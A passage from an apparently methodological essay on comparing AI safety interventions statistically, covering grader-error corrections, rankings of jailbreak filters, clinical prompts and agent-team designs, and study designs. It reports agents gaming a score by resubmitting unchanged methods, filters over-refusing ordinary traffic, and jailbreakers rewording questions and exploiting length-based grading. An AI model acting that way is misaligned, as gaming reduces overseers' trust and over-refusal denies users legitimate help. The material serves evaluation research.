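Suppose the company with the email assistant switches to a model as its grader. Humans label 300 outputs for calibration. The model flags 90 of the 100 failures and passes 190 of the 200 acceptable outputs, so its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95. In the main test it flags 64 of 200 emails without the filter and 32 of 200 with it, an observed relative difference of −50 percent. The corrected rates are

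control: (0.32 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 31.8%

treated: (0.16 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 12.9%

The corrected relative difference is −59 percent. Both rates are divided by the same 0.85, so it cancels when we divide one rate by the other:

corrected relative difference = (OT − OC) / (OC − (1 − Sp))

where OC and OT are the observed rates. The sensitivity has disappeared. A team that only wants the relative difference, and can assume equal errors in both arms, should therefore spend its human labels on estimating how often the grader flags acceptable outputs.

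The specificity is also an estimate, so the interval should include its uncertainty. This adds one more beta distribution to the Monte Carlo calculation. With a flat prior, 190 passes and 10 false alarms give Beta(191, 11). Each draw then applies the formula to a control rate, a treated rate and a specificity. For the filter, the uncorrected interval is about −66 to −27 percent, and the corrected one is about −80 to −34 percent. The corrected interval is wider, but the smallest reduction in it rises from 27 to 34 percent, because a false-alarm rate that is equal in both groups can only shrink the measured effect.

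*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) similarly includes uncertainty about the grader's error rates in its intervals. The study used a model to identify which of 65,704 pairs drawn from peer reviews were similar. On labelled pairs, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (its sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (its specificity). In each of 10,000 rounds, the study drew new values for both rates and resampled the reviewed papers.

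For a single corrected rate, Lee and colleagues use an approximation that shows where the uncertainty comes from. With O for the observed rate, n test runs, and a calibration set of m₀ acceptable outputs and m₁ failures,

variance ≈ [O(1 − O)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Extra test runs shrink only the first term, so they can't remove the uncertainty about the grader. The whole sum is divided by J², so for the same sum, the standard error is five times as large with a J of 0.2 as with a J of 1.

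Correcting for a grader's errors is sometimes worthwhile only if the grader is very good. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals that ignored the grader's errors almost never contained the true rate, while corrected intervals did about 95 percent of the time. But when they tested seven models as graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none was good enough to make the correction worthwhile. Estimating the rate directly from the same number of human labels, without an AI grader, would have given a lower variance.

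### When the correction makes things worse

The correction can produce impossible rates when the estimated specificity is wrong. With the physicians' figures for the clinical study, the corrected failure rate is 7.9 percent in the control arm and −37 percent in the treated arm. Lee and colleagues set interval endpoints below zero to zero. If an analyst did the same to the treated rate, the relative difference would be −100 percent, and the evidence prompt would appear to prevent every failure. A corrected rate that far below zero is a sign that the error rates don't apply to that arm, so the study shouldn't get a corrected score.

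A smaller mismatch is harder to notice because it gives plausible results. Suppose an analyst measures the grader's errors in the control arm and applies them to both arms. Adapted from a formula in Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the error in the corrected treated rate is

[pT × (SeT − SeC) − (1 − pT) × (SpT − SpC)] / JC

Suppose an intervention cuts the true rate of unacceptable answers from 10 to 5 percent, and the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 in both arms. Its specificity is 0.95 in the control arm and 0.98 in the treated arm, perhaps because the intervention makes acceptable answers easier to recognize. Correcting both arms with the control arm's specificity gives a treated rate of 1.6 percent, which is too low by 0.95 × 0.03 / 0.85, or 3.4 percentage points. The true reduction of 50 percent then looks like 84 percent. The uncorrected reduction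 would be 53 percent, which is close to the truth only because two errors happen to offset each other.

Fiedler found that the sign can even reverse. The experiment compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The grader, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and judged whether it led to the right one. Although the experiment measured accuracy and not safety, the two models play the same role as two arms. On biology questions, Gemma was truly more accurate by 4.8 percentage points:

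| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates measured on Qwen only | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates measured on each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The grader recognised 99 percent of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75 percent of Gemma's. Correcting Gemma's results with Qwen's error rates amplified that mismatch. Measuring the grader's errors separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the grader's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was 0.09 for Gemma, so the interval was too wide to be useful.

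Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, all with intervals. In biology, readers would then have had a clear warning. But on mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, even though the shared correction turned a true gap of 0.3 points into a confident estimate of −8.9.

Lee and colleagues argue that one calibration set can be reused because the grader and its instructions stay the same. Their method does allow the share of correct answers to differ between the calibration set and the test. But it also requires the grader to treat correct answers the same way whoever wrote them, and the grader didn't do so on Fiedler's biology questions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* relies on a similar assumption, because its calibration set contained no pairs in which humans wrote both reviews. It calls this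 assumption plausible but untested.

### Labelling a sample from each arm

Another approach, *prediction-powered inference*, measures the grader's average error in each arm and subtracts it. Humans label a random sample of the arm's own outputs, and then

corrected rate = grader's rate on all outputs + (human rate − grader's rate) on the labelled sample

Suppose the grader flags 30 percent of 1,000 treated outputs. In a random sample of 50 of them, the grader flags 16 (32 percent) and humans flag 10 (20 percent). Subtracting the 12-point difference from 30 percent gives a corrected rate of 18 percent. The method doesn't assume that errors are equal in both arms, and it doesn't divide by J. A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader less weight when its verdicts correlate poorly with the human ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more efficient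 than the Rogan–Gladen correction for yes/no verdicts.

In Arawjo's essay example, the corrected test no longer showed a difference between topics (p = 0.31). In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly showed Gemma ahead but put its lead at 14.9 points, three times the true size. Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference is biased when the labelled outputs fail at a different rate from the rest. That is a good reason not to reuse an old calibration set, but the objection doesn't apply when the labels come from a random sample of the same arm.

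Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels per condition and treats 15 as the minimum. The grader then adds less information than its thousands of verdicts suggest. If ρ is the correlation between human and AI verdicts, and humans label L of N outputs, the result is about as precise as one from this many human labels alone:

effective number of labels = L / (1 − ρ² × (1 − L/N))

With 30 labels among 300 outputs and a ρ² of 0.4, that is 47.

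For many safety tests, 47 labels are far too few. If the treated arm fails 5 percent of the time, a random sample of 30 outputs contains one or two failures on average, which is too few to estimate a relative difference. It is probably better to have an AI grader screen all the outputs and people check every one it flags. This removes the false alarms, and the failures the grader missed cancel in the ratio if it missed the same share in both arms. In the clinical study, physicians would have had to read 888 flagged answers instead of all 2,400. They would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged answers from each arm, because the ratio is still wrong if the evidence prompt made unsafe answers harder for the grader to spot.

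## A worked comparison of published interventions

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 report enough detail to complete the calculation for five interventions. Two are from the clinical study, the evidence prompt and the neutral prompt with the same headings but no instruction to hold back. The other three are a pair of jailbreak filters, counted as one intervention, and two ways of organising a team of AI agents.

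*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters that Anthropic built around its Claude models. One reads what the user sends, and the other reads the model's answer as the model writes it. Both are language models trained on examples that another model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content (the "constitution"). In the main automated test, the team made 5,681 jailbreak attempts on ten questions about chemical weapons, using techniques it had kept out of the filters' training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 86 percent of the attempts with only its own safety training, and to less than 5 percent with the filters added.

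*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, each team wrote a program that picks 50 news articles to recommend out of 90, half of which are misinformation. The articles with the most views are mostly false, so a team has to trade popularity against accuracy. The unwanted outcome is the share of the 50 articles that are misinformation, which averaged 25 percent for ordinary teams. In one variant, the manager made one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and able to change any file. In another, the manager also wrote a safety specification for all the programmers before dividing up the work.

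### The ranking

| Intervention | Control | Treated | Sample (control / treated) | Relative difference | 95% interval | Least bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 86% | under 5% | 5,681 attempts in each | −94% or better | −95% to −93% | 93% |
| Evidence prompt | 49.3% | 24.7% | 1,200 answers in each | −50% | −54% to −45% | 45% |
| Safety lead and specification | 25% | 16.5% | 238 / 197 runs | −34% | −45% to −22% | 22% |
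| Neutral prompt with headings | 46.7% | 37.7% | 480 answers in each | −19% | −30% to −6% | 6% |
| Safety lead alone | 25% | 23.5% | 238 / 170 runs | −6% | −19% to +9% | 0% |

The filters' interval is based on a treated rate of exactly 5 percent, the worst rate consistent with the published figure. The evidence prompt's interval is based on the paired counts. Afrasyab doesn't give paired counts for the neutral prompt, so that prompt's interval is calculated as if the two arms were independent and is probably too wide.

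The calculation for the agent teams uses the version for averages, as with cholesterol, because each run produces a share of false articles rather than a pass or fail. Each treated average is the baseline plus the study's estimated gain, which adjusts for the mix of models. The intervals treat runs as independent and use a standard deviation of 18 points for every arm, since Srinivasan and colleagues report only a pooled value.

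The next table lists the conditions behind those numbers.

| | Filters | Clinical prompts | Agent teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Giving harmful answers about chemical weapons | Giving overconfident medical advice | Recommending misinformation |
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Four models from four companies | Five Claude models |
| Prompts | Jailbreaks aimed at ten questions | 300 medical items, or 120 for the neutral prompt | One programming task |
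| Attempts | Each jailbreak counts separately | One answer per item and model | One finished program per run |
| Scaffold | Chat, with filters in the treated arm | None | Nine agents with shared files |
| Grader | AI models with a scoring rubric | GPT-5.4-nano | A count of labelled articles |

The filters' interval is the narrowest by far, but it applies only to these ten questions. A filter can block some questions about chemical weapons much better than others. When Anthropic paid outsiders to attack an earlier version of the filters, also with ten questions, more than 30 of their reports beat the filters on the easiest question and four did on the hardest. If attempts at the same question had a correlation of only 0.1, the 5,681 attempts would carry as much information about other questions as 98 independent ones. The score would then drop from 93 to about 87 percent, which would still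 rank first. The row also describes a system from early 2025, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version.

### Two orderings that hold

The five interventions make ten pairs. In two of those pairs, both interventions come from the same study and share a control arm, so they match on most of the conditions in the table.

The first pair is the evidence prompt and the neutral prompt. On the 480 answers for which Afrasyab tried both, the failure rate was 14.8 points lower with the evidence prompt (published interval 11.6 to 17.8), so chance is a poor explanation. The evidence prompt scores 41 percent on this smaller sample if we treat the arms as independent, compared with 6 percent for the neutral prompt. The remaining doubt is about the grader, which raised many false alarms. It may have raised fewer when an answer asked for missing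 information, which could exaggerate the gap because the models did this in 64 percent of answers with the evidence prompt and 15 percent with the neutral one.

The second pair is the safety lead with and without the written specification. The combination left 16.5 percent misinformation, and the lead alone left 23.5 percent. The interval for this gap is roughly 3 to 11 points, and grading can't have biased the result toward either arm because the grader only counted labels. The combination did better on average across the five models, but the lead alone had the slightly larger gain with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

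Even within one study, a ranking may not hold from one task to another. Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Here the safety score is the share of sepsis cases the program catches. The table shows the average gain over ordinary teams on each task, in percentage points.

| Intervention | Sepsis cases caught | Articles that aren't misinformation |
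|---|---|---|
| Safety lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Safety lead alone | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Specification alone | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Group chat for all nine agents | +12.5 | +4.3 |

The combination ranked first on both tasks, but the safety lead alone ranked second on the sepsis task and last on the news task. Its advantage over the group chat on sepsis is too large to be chance, but the group chat's advantage on news could be chance. A developer who had seen only the news results might choose the group chat, which was about half as effective on sepsis.

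Srinivasan and colleagues offer a partial explanation. On the sepsis task, most of the lead's gain was associated with someone running the finished program on real data, noticing that it was missing patients, and trying to fix it. Ordinary teams noticed harm in 27 percent of sepsis runs but in only 7 percent of news runs. The lead may have done so little for the recommender because a lead can't fix a problem that nobody has noticed. The written specification helped on both tasks, seemingly by making each programmer more cautious.

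### Eight orderings that fail

The other eight pairs combine interventions from different studies, and all eight break the method's basic condition that both interventions address the same phenomenon. Corliss and colleagues allow almost everything else to differ, but overconfident medical advice isn't the same phenomenon as recommending false news, so a stricter reader could end the comparison here.

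A funder with one budget for all of these problems might ask which intervention did most for the problem it was meant to solve. The orderings don't hold even for that looser question, for reasons that differ from pair to pair.

Take the evidence prompt, which scores 45 percent, and the safety lead with a specification, which scores 22. Only 45 of the 90 news articles are genuine, so any full list of 50 has to include at least five false ones. Ten of the 25 points in the baseline are therefore out of reach, and even a perfect team could only achieve a reduction of 60 percent. Subtracting those ten points from both arms gives

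(6.5 − 15) / 15 = −57 percent

with an interval of about −74 to −37 percent. The score rises from 22 to 37 without any change in what the agents did.

The evidence prompt's score is just as movable. It depends on how many of the medical cases lack information:

| Cases in the clinical study | Standard prompt | Evidence prompt | Relative difference | Least bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' questions with details removed | 46.5% | 14.9% | −68% | 60% |
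| Diagnostic cases with test results missing | 54.5% | 26.7% | −51% | 38% |
| Complete diagnostic cases | 64.0% | 57.3% | −10% | 0% |

Nearly half of the study's items were of the first kind. A test built mostly from complete cases would have shown a much weaker effect, placing the evidence prompt below the agent teams. The estimate also depends on the grader, since the second grader's verdicts imply a reduction of at least 76 percent, as calculated earlier. The reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to more than three quarters, so the prompt could rank above or below the agent teams.

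Random variation is enough to explain the order of the neutral prompt (6 percent) and the safety lead alone (0 percent), because their intervals overlap for most of their length. The same floor of unavoidable false articles and doubts about the clinical grader affect the remaining two pairs of a clinical prompt and an agent team.

That leaves the four pairs that include the filters, where the gaps are much larger. Could anything close a gap between 93 and 0 percent? The sepsis task shows that it could. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the safety lead raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 78.9 points, and the lead with the specification raised it by 84.2. Since no program can catch more than 100 percent, ordinary teams must have caught at most 15.8 percent and missed at least 84.2 percent. They can't have missed more than 100 percent either. The lead therefore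 removed between

78.9 / 100 = 79 percent and 78.9 / 84.2 = 94 percent

of the missed cases. The intervention at the bottom of the chart would sit near the filters at the top if its row had come from the other task and a single model. With Claude Opus 4.1, on the other hand, the safety lead had no effect on sepsis at all.

The choice of test items also helped the filters. Sharma and colleagues removed jailbreaks that couldn't get a harmful answer even from a model without safety training. This is sensible, because a jailbreak that produces nonsense isn't a threat, but it partly explains the high baseline of 86 percent. The clinical study and the agent study didn't select their items by whether the untreated model failed on them. If the filters removed the same share of successes among the discarded jailbreaks, adding those jailbreaks back would hardly change the relative difference, but the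 absolute difference of 81 points would shrink in proportion to the baseline.

The filters may well be the strongest of the five, but the ranking isn't evidence that they are, because the choice of task, case mix or grader can change a score by more than most of the gaps in the table.

### Similar reductions with different numbers of failures left

In a second test of Anthropic's filters, Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the prompts that outsiders had written while attacking the earlier version, and ran them through several systems. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16 percent of the prompts, and ordinary safety training lowered this to 14 percent. Adding the input filter reduced it to 2 percent, and adding the output filter as well reduced it to 0.5 percent. The paper gives the sample size only as a proportion, so these results can't have an interval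 or a row in the ranking.

| Test | Without filters | With filters | Relative difference | Successes left per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks aimed at chemical-weapons questions | 86% | 5% at most | −94% | up to 50 |
| Outsiders' prompts against the earlier version | 14% | 0.5% | −96% | 5 |

These two results would look almost the same on a contra-analysis chart, but up to ten times as many attempts succeed in the first test as in the second. Most of that gap comes from the baselines, which differ by a factor of six. If attempts are independent, someone who tried 20 jailbreaks would get at least one harmful answer about 64 percent of the time at a 5 percent success rate, and about 10 percent of the time at 0.5 percent. A company that has to keep successful attacks below some limit needs to know the success rate after the intervention, which the chart doesn't show.

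The two tests used different questions and different criteria for success, so their results don't show that the earlier filters were ten times as good. In the second test, an answer had to contain at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give, and many of the prompts couldn't produce that from any model. Sharma and colleagues think the outsiders had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters. In one example, a question about extracting a toxin became a question about extracting protein. Other prompts asked for very long answers, which earned points on the rubric for length alone. Much of the apparent success in the reports therefore came from exploiting how answers were graded.

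Anthropic built the filters mainly to prevent a *universal* jailbreak, a single technique that works on nearly every dangerous question, rather than to reduce the success rate per attempt. It worried most about universal jailbreaks because someone with no expertise needs help with many steps in a row. Outsiders spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one and submitted 113 reports. None of the reported techniques got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail. That result has no control arm, so it can't go on a chart of relative differences, but it is probably more informative about the danger than either row above.

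### What the evidence prompt costs

A model can score well on a chart of unsafe answers by declining to commit. On Afrasyab's 330 answerable cases, the evidence prompt lowered the share of correct diagnoses from 80.3 to 50.3 percent and raised the share of cases in which the model declined to commit from 12.7 to 46.4 percent.

The overall fall of 30 points is a misleading average. The four models lost 2, 7, 10 and 58 points, so the overall fall would be about 19 points if each model had supplied the same number of cases. The figure can only be 30 if Gemini, which lost 58, supplied between about 42 and 50 percent of the cases. This is another reason to report such results separately for each model.

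Whether the prompt is worth using depends on how often real questions lack information. Suppose that an unsafe answer to an incomplete question is exactly as bad as a lost diagnosis on a complete one. Then the prompt breaks even when

share of incomplete questions = loss / (gain + loss)

where the gain is the fall in unsafe answers and the loss is the fall in correct diagnoses.

| Model | Fall in unsafe answers | Fall in correct diagnoses | Break-even share of incomplete questions |
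|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3 points | 2 points | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.0 points | 7 points | 14% |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.3 points | 10 points | 61% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.0 points | 58 points | 66% |

For GPT-5.5 and Claude, the prompt does more good than harm even if only one question in seven is incomplete. For Gemini, two thirds of questions would have to be incomplete. Afrasyab calls the trade-off unfavourable for Gemini, and Grok is in much the same position by these figures, because it gave so few unsafe answers to begin with. These break-even shares are rough, because about one in seven items in the main test was a complete case and the grader's false alarms probably inflate the gains. A hospital might decide that one dangerous answer is worse than several missed diagnoses, which would lower all four shares.

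The ranking by least bound shows none of this. Gemini scored 29 percent for unsafe answers and GPT-5.5 scored 27 percent, so a manager who looked only at the scores would think the prompt suited Gemini slightly better.

The prompt's rank depends on the outcome chosen, even among measures of harm. The same grader also recorded potentially harmful treatment recommendations, which fell from 13.2 to 3.3 percent of answers. That is a 75 percent reduction, with a lower bound of about 64 percent. Unsafe overconfidence fell by 50 percent, with a lower bound of 45 percent. A team that chose its main outcome after seeing both results could raise its lower bound by nearly 20 percentage points.

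The other interventions have drawbacks too. Anthropic's earlier filters let only 0.5 percent of attacks succeed, but they also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made them unusable in practice. The later filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 percent. Both versions would rank near the top of the chart. In the agent teams, a safer program usually recommends less popular articles or treats more patients, because the researchers chose conflicting goals.

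### Ten failures under one team's conditions

Comparisons are easier when a single team sets the conditions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods against ten kinds of unwanted behaviour. Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on one behaviour at a time. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score, then kept trying for up to 48 hours. The agents weren't allowed to use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

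The study's score is the same quantity that contra-analysis uses. It is called "headroom closed", the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that a method closes:

headroom closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If the score is the share of acceptable outputs, then 1 minus the score is the failure rate, and the formula gives the relative fall in failures. Chen and colleagues also avoided tiny baselines by admitting a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9, which left a gap of at least 0.1 to close.

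The best results come from the first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026).

| Behaviour | Model trained | Methods tried | Best headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (gaming a measure of success) | Qwen3.5-2B | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 163 | 82% |
| Obeying injected instructions | Qwen3.5-2B | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 152 | 67% |
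| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violations | Phi-4-mini | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 221 | 26% |

Methods can be ranked within a row. For example, all 163 methods against deception used the same model, training budget, benchmarks and graders. Comparisons between rows lack most of these controls. The team spread five models over the ten behaviours, choosing for each behaviour the suitable model with the most room to improve, and even rows that share a model use different benchmarks. The table shows that these agents got further on the deception tests than on the sycophancy tests, which doesn't establish that deception is easier to cure.

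Each percentage is also a geometric mean across three to five benchmarks (for three, the cube root of the product), not an ordinary failure rate. A method that closes 90, 90 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks gets 43 percent, whereas a simple average would give 63. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets zero. This is a good way to stop an agent from neglecting a benchmark, but it means that the 67 percent for jailbreaks doesn't come from a single pair of control and treated rates. Comparing that figure with the 94 percent for Anthropic's filters gives little evidence about whether training or filtering works better, even though both concern jailbreaks. The filters protected a much larger model against attacks on ten chemical-weapons questions, while the trained model had to resist three kinds of attack on many sorts of harmful request, with no outside help.

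Picking the best of 150 or more methods adds an upward bias, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If 150 methods with no effect were each tested on 200 items with a 50 percent failure rate, and their results varied independently, the luckiest would appear to remove about 19 percent of failures. Combining three benchmarks with a geometric mean, which requires progress on all of them, lowers that to about 9 percent. Luck therefore can't explain most of the results in the table, although it could account for a noticeable part of the 26 percent for sycophancy. A monitor also detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance.

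The study kept one benchmark for each behaviour hidden from the agents, which is a better safeguard than an estimate of the bias. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The study also ran open-ended conversations designed to provoke the behaviour, and the chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost all of them. The conversations were scored from 1 to 10, so the scores can confirm the direction of an effect but not a percentage.

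The comparison with human researchers is less even. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Both sides faced the same tests, but each human idea was tried once and could not be revised, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

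The ranking included a check on usefulness. A method scored zero if it damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions enough that the 95 percent interval for the trained model lay entirely below the interval for the untrained one. Human ideas passed this check with a positive score on only four of the seven behaviours, and on those four the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea.

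However, with 200 or 300 questions per test, the check catches only losses of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following got worse under all ten reported methods, and five of them lowered it by 9.5 to 12 points without being rejected. A developer willing to lose at most 5 points would have to require evidence that the loss is small enough, as the most bound does, and accept a method only if the whole interval for its loss stayed below 5 points, which would rule out all five of those methods.

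## Study designs and models that allow a valid comparison

The interval of about −54 to −45 percent for the evidence prompt in the clinical study describes the average effect over the four models that Afrasyab tested. A hospital that uses a fifth model needs a much wider interval to rank the prompt, because the prompt's effect varied from model to model. The table shows the ratio of the treated rate to the control rate and its natural logarithm.

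| Model | Unsafe answers out of 300 | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 175 → 46 | 0.26 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | 36 → 17 | 0.47 | −0.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 139 → 81 | 0.58 | −0.54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 242 → 152 | 0.63 | −0.47 |

The log ratios average −0.773, with a standard deviation of 0.394. If we treat the four models as a random sample and the log ratios as normally distributed, a rough 95 percent *prediction range* for one more model is

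−0.773 ± 3.18 × 0.394 × √(1 + 1/4) = −2.18 to +0.63

where 3.18 is the cut-off from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Converted back to percentages, the range runs from −89 to +88 percent. The prompt might remove nearly all of a fifth model's unsafe answers or almost double them.

That sounds too pessimistic for a prompt that helped all four models. Sampling error in each model's result accounts for part of the spread, but removing an estimate of it only narrows the range to about −87 to +68 percent. The small number of models widens the range more. If 30 models had shown the same spread, the range would be about −80 to +5 percent.

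These models are not a random sample, either. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied a leaderboard of more than 4,000 models and noted that many entries are modified copies of a few base models. Counting such copies as independent makes results look more precise than they are. The four clinical models at least come from four companies, but their results are weak evidence about, for example, a small open model that a hospital runs on its own computers.

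Prompts and scaffolds vary too. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on testing agents that operate computers, warns that intervals computed by resampling only the runs dramatically understate uncertainty. It instead resamples the scenarios, then the configurations within each scenario, then the runs. This accounts for variation among the conditions in the test, but not for conditions the test left out.

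### Crossed designs

The most reliable way to compare interventions is to test them all on the same models, prompts and scaffolds, with the same number of attempts and the same grader. Statisticians call this a *crossed* design. It removes most of the problems with choosing a scale. On any one model, all the interventions share a control rate, so the one with the lowest treated rate has the largest absolute difference, the largest relative reduction and the strongest odds ratio.

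Testing both interventions on the same models also makes variation between models less harmful to the comparison. If Claude responds strongly to safety prompts in general, the gap between two prompts' effects will vary less across models than either effect alone.

The cost grows quickly because the numbers multiply. Five interventions and a control, on four models with three scaffolds and 200 prompts, take 14,400 runs with one attempt each. So it matters where the runs go. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked this out for rankings of AI models on 22 agent benchmarks. Their formula also works for interventions if we put interventions in the place of models:

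reliability = V / (V + VP/nP + VS/nS + VR/(nP × nS))

V is the variance of the interventions' true average effects. VP and VS measure how much the interventions' relative standing depends on the prompt and on the scaffold, VR is the remaining noise, and nP and nS are the numbers of prompts and scaffolds. Reliability is the squared correlation between measured and true effects. Here is a made-up example with V = 1, VP = 2, VS = 1 and VR = 3.3:

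| Design | Runs per intervention | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 1 scaffold | 100 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 prompts, 1 scaffold | 10,000 | 0.50 |
| 25 prompts, 4 scaffolds | 100 | 0.73 |

Using a hundred times as many prompts barely helps, while adding three scaffolds helps a great deal without requiring more runs. Real data can show the same pattern. For Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, Hardy, Azam and colleagues estimate that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. They also estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running all nine in full costs more than $47,000, but running about 14 tasks from each would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144. These benchmarks measure what models can do, and nobody seems to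 have made the same estimates for safety interventions.

Stopping evaluations early also saves money. Pilditch found that UK AISI's stopping tool would have cut 57 to 97 percent of the planned runs in nine trial evaluations, while changing the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. That error is small compared with a failure rate of 30 percent, but it is more than half of a failure rate of 1 percent.

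A crossed design can't correct a flaw in the evaluation that favours one intervention. If the grader gives longer answers higher scores, or the test uses the same jailbreaks that one team trained on, every comparison is biased. Access is also an obstacle, because outsiders can't retrain a closed model or use a company's private filter. The results apply only to the conditions tested, so adding another model could change the ranking.

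### Anchors and indirect comparisons

Teams that can't share a whole test can share an *anchor*, a fixed public intervention that each of them tests alongside its own. It could be a particular warning in the system prompt. Suppose one team tests intervention A and another tests intervention B, with 2,000 runs per arm:

| Arm | Failure rate in test 1 | Failure rate in test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40% | 10% |
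| Anchor | 30% | 5% |
| A | 20% | not tested |
| B | not tested | 4% |

We can compare A with B through either of the two shared arms:

through no intervention: (20/40) / (4/10) = 1.25

through the anchor: (20/30) / (4/5) = 0.83

A leaves 25 percent more failures than B by the first calculation but 17 percent fewer by the second. Contra-analysis in effect uses the first, because it compares each intervention with its own untreated control.

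The two answers differ by a factor of 1.5 because the anchor removed a quarter of the failures in the first test and half in the second. Chance is a poor explanation, since the 95 percent interval for that factor is about 1.2 to 1.9. The effect of at least one intervention evidently depends on the test, so neither answer is reliable. This problem was detectable only because both tests included the anchor.

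Network meta-analysis relies on the same kind of indirect comparison. It assumes *transitivity*, which means that *effect modifiers*, the factors that change the size of an effect, are distributed similarly across the comparisons. *Is network meta-analysis as valid as standard pairwise meta-analysis?* explains that the indirect comparison is biased if they aren't. In medicine, effect modifiers might be age or severity of disease. In AI evaluations, they include the model, the kind of request, the number of attempts and, in the clinical study, the share of cases with missing information.

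*Evaluating the Quality of Evidence from a Network Meta-Analysis* argues against rating indirect evidence lower than direct evidence by default, because it can be just as reliable under some conditions. But reviewers have to judge whether those conditions hold. According to *NMAstudio 2.0*, no statistical test can establish transitivity, and many published network meta-analyses either don't check it or report the check badly.

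An anchor that works equally well in both tests is some evidence that A and B would each do so too, but it doesn't prove it. The evidence is stronger if the anchor works by a similar mechanism to the interventions. A warning prompt is a reasonable anchor for other prompts but a poor one for filters, which may fail on quite different inputs.

An anchor requires each team to run one extra arm. Indirect comparisons are also less precise than direct ones because they combine the errors of four arms instead of two. If all the arms are equally noisy, an indirect comparison needs about four times as many runs in total to be as precise as a direct one.

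### Multilevel models

Often the available studies cover only parts of the grid of models, prompts and scaffolds. A *multilevel* model, also called a hierarchical or mixed model, can combine them if they overlap enough. It estimates the effect of each condition and how much conditions of the same kind vary. A simple version for failures is

log odds of failure = model + prompt + scaffold + intervention + (intervention × model) + (intervention × scaffold)

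The last two terms are *interactions*, which let an intervention's effect differ between models or scaffolds. Afrasyab fitted a regression with an interaction between prompt and model, and recommends reporting the effect for each model instead of a single pooled number. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) also includes an interaction, between modality and web search, and adds a term for each prompt because the same prompts recur in every condition.

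*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software that UK AISI has released for models of this kind. The software uses *partial pooling*, which moves each estimate towards the average of its group, and moves noisy estimates further. A simple version applied to the clinical study would shrink Claude's 74 percent reduction to about 71 percent. If Claude had answered only 30 questions, with the same failure rates, the estimate would shrink to about 60 percent. Treating the interventions themselves as a group would also shrink the estimate for an intervention that ranked first among twenty small tests by luck.

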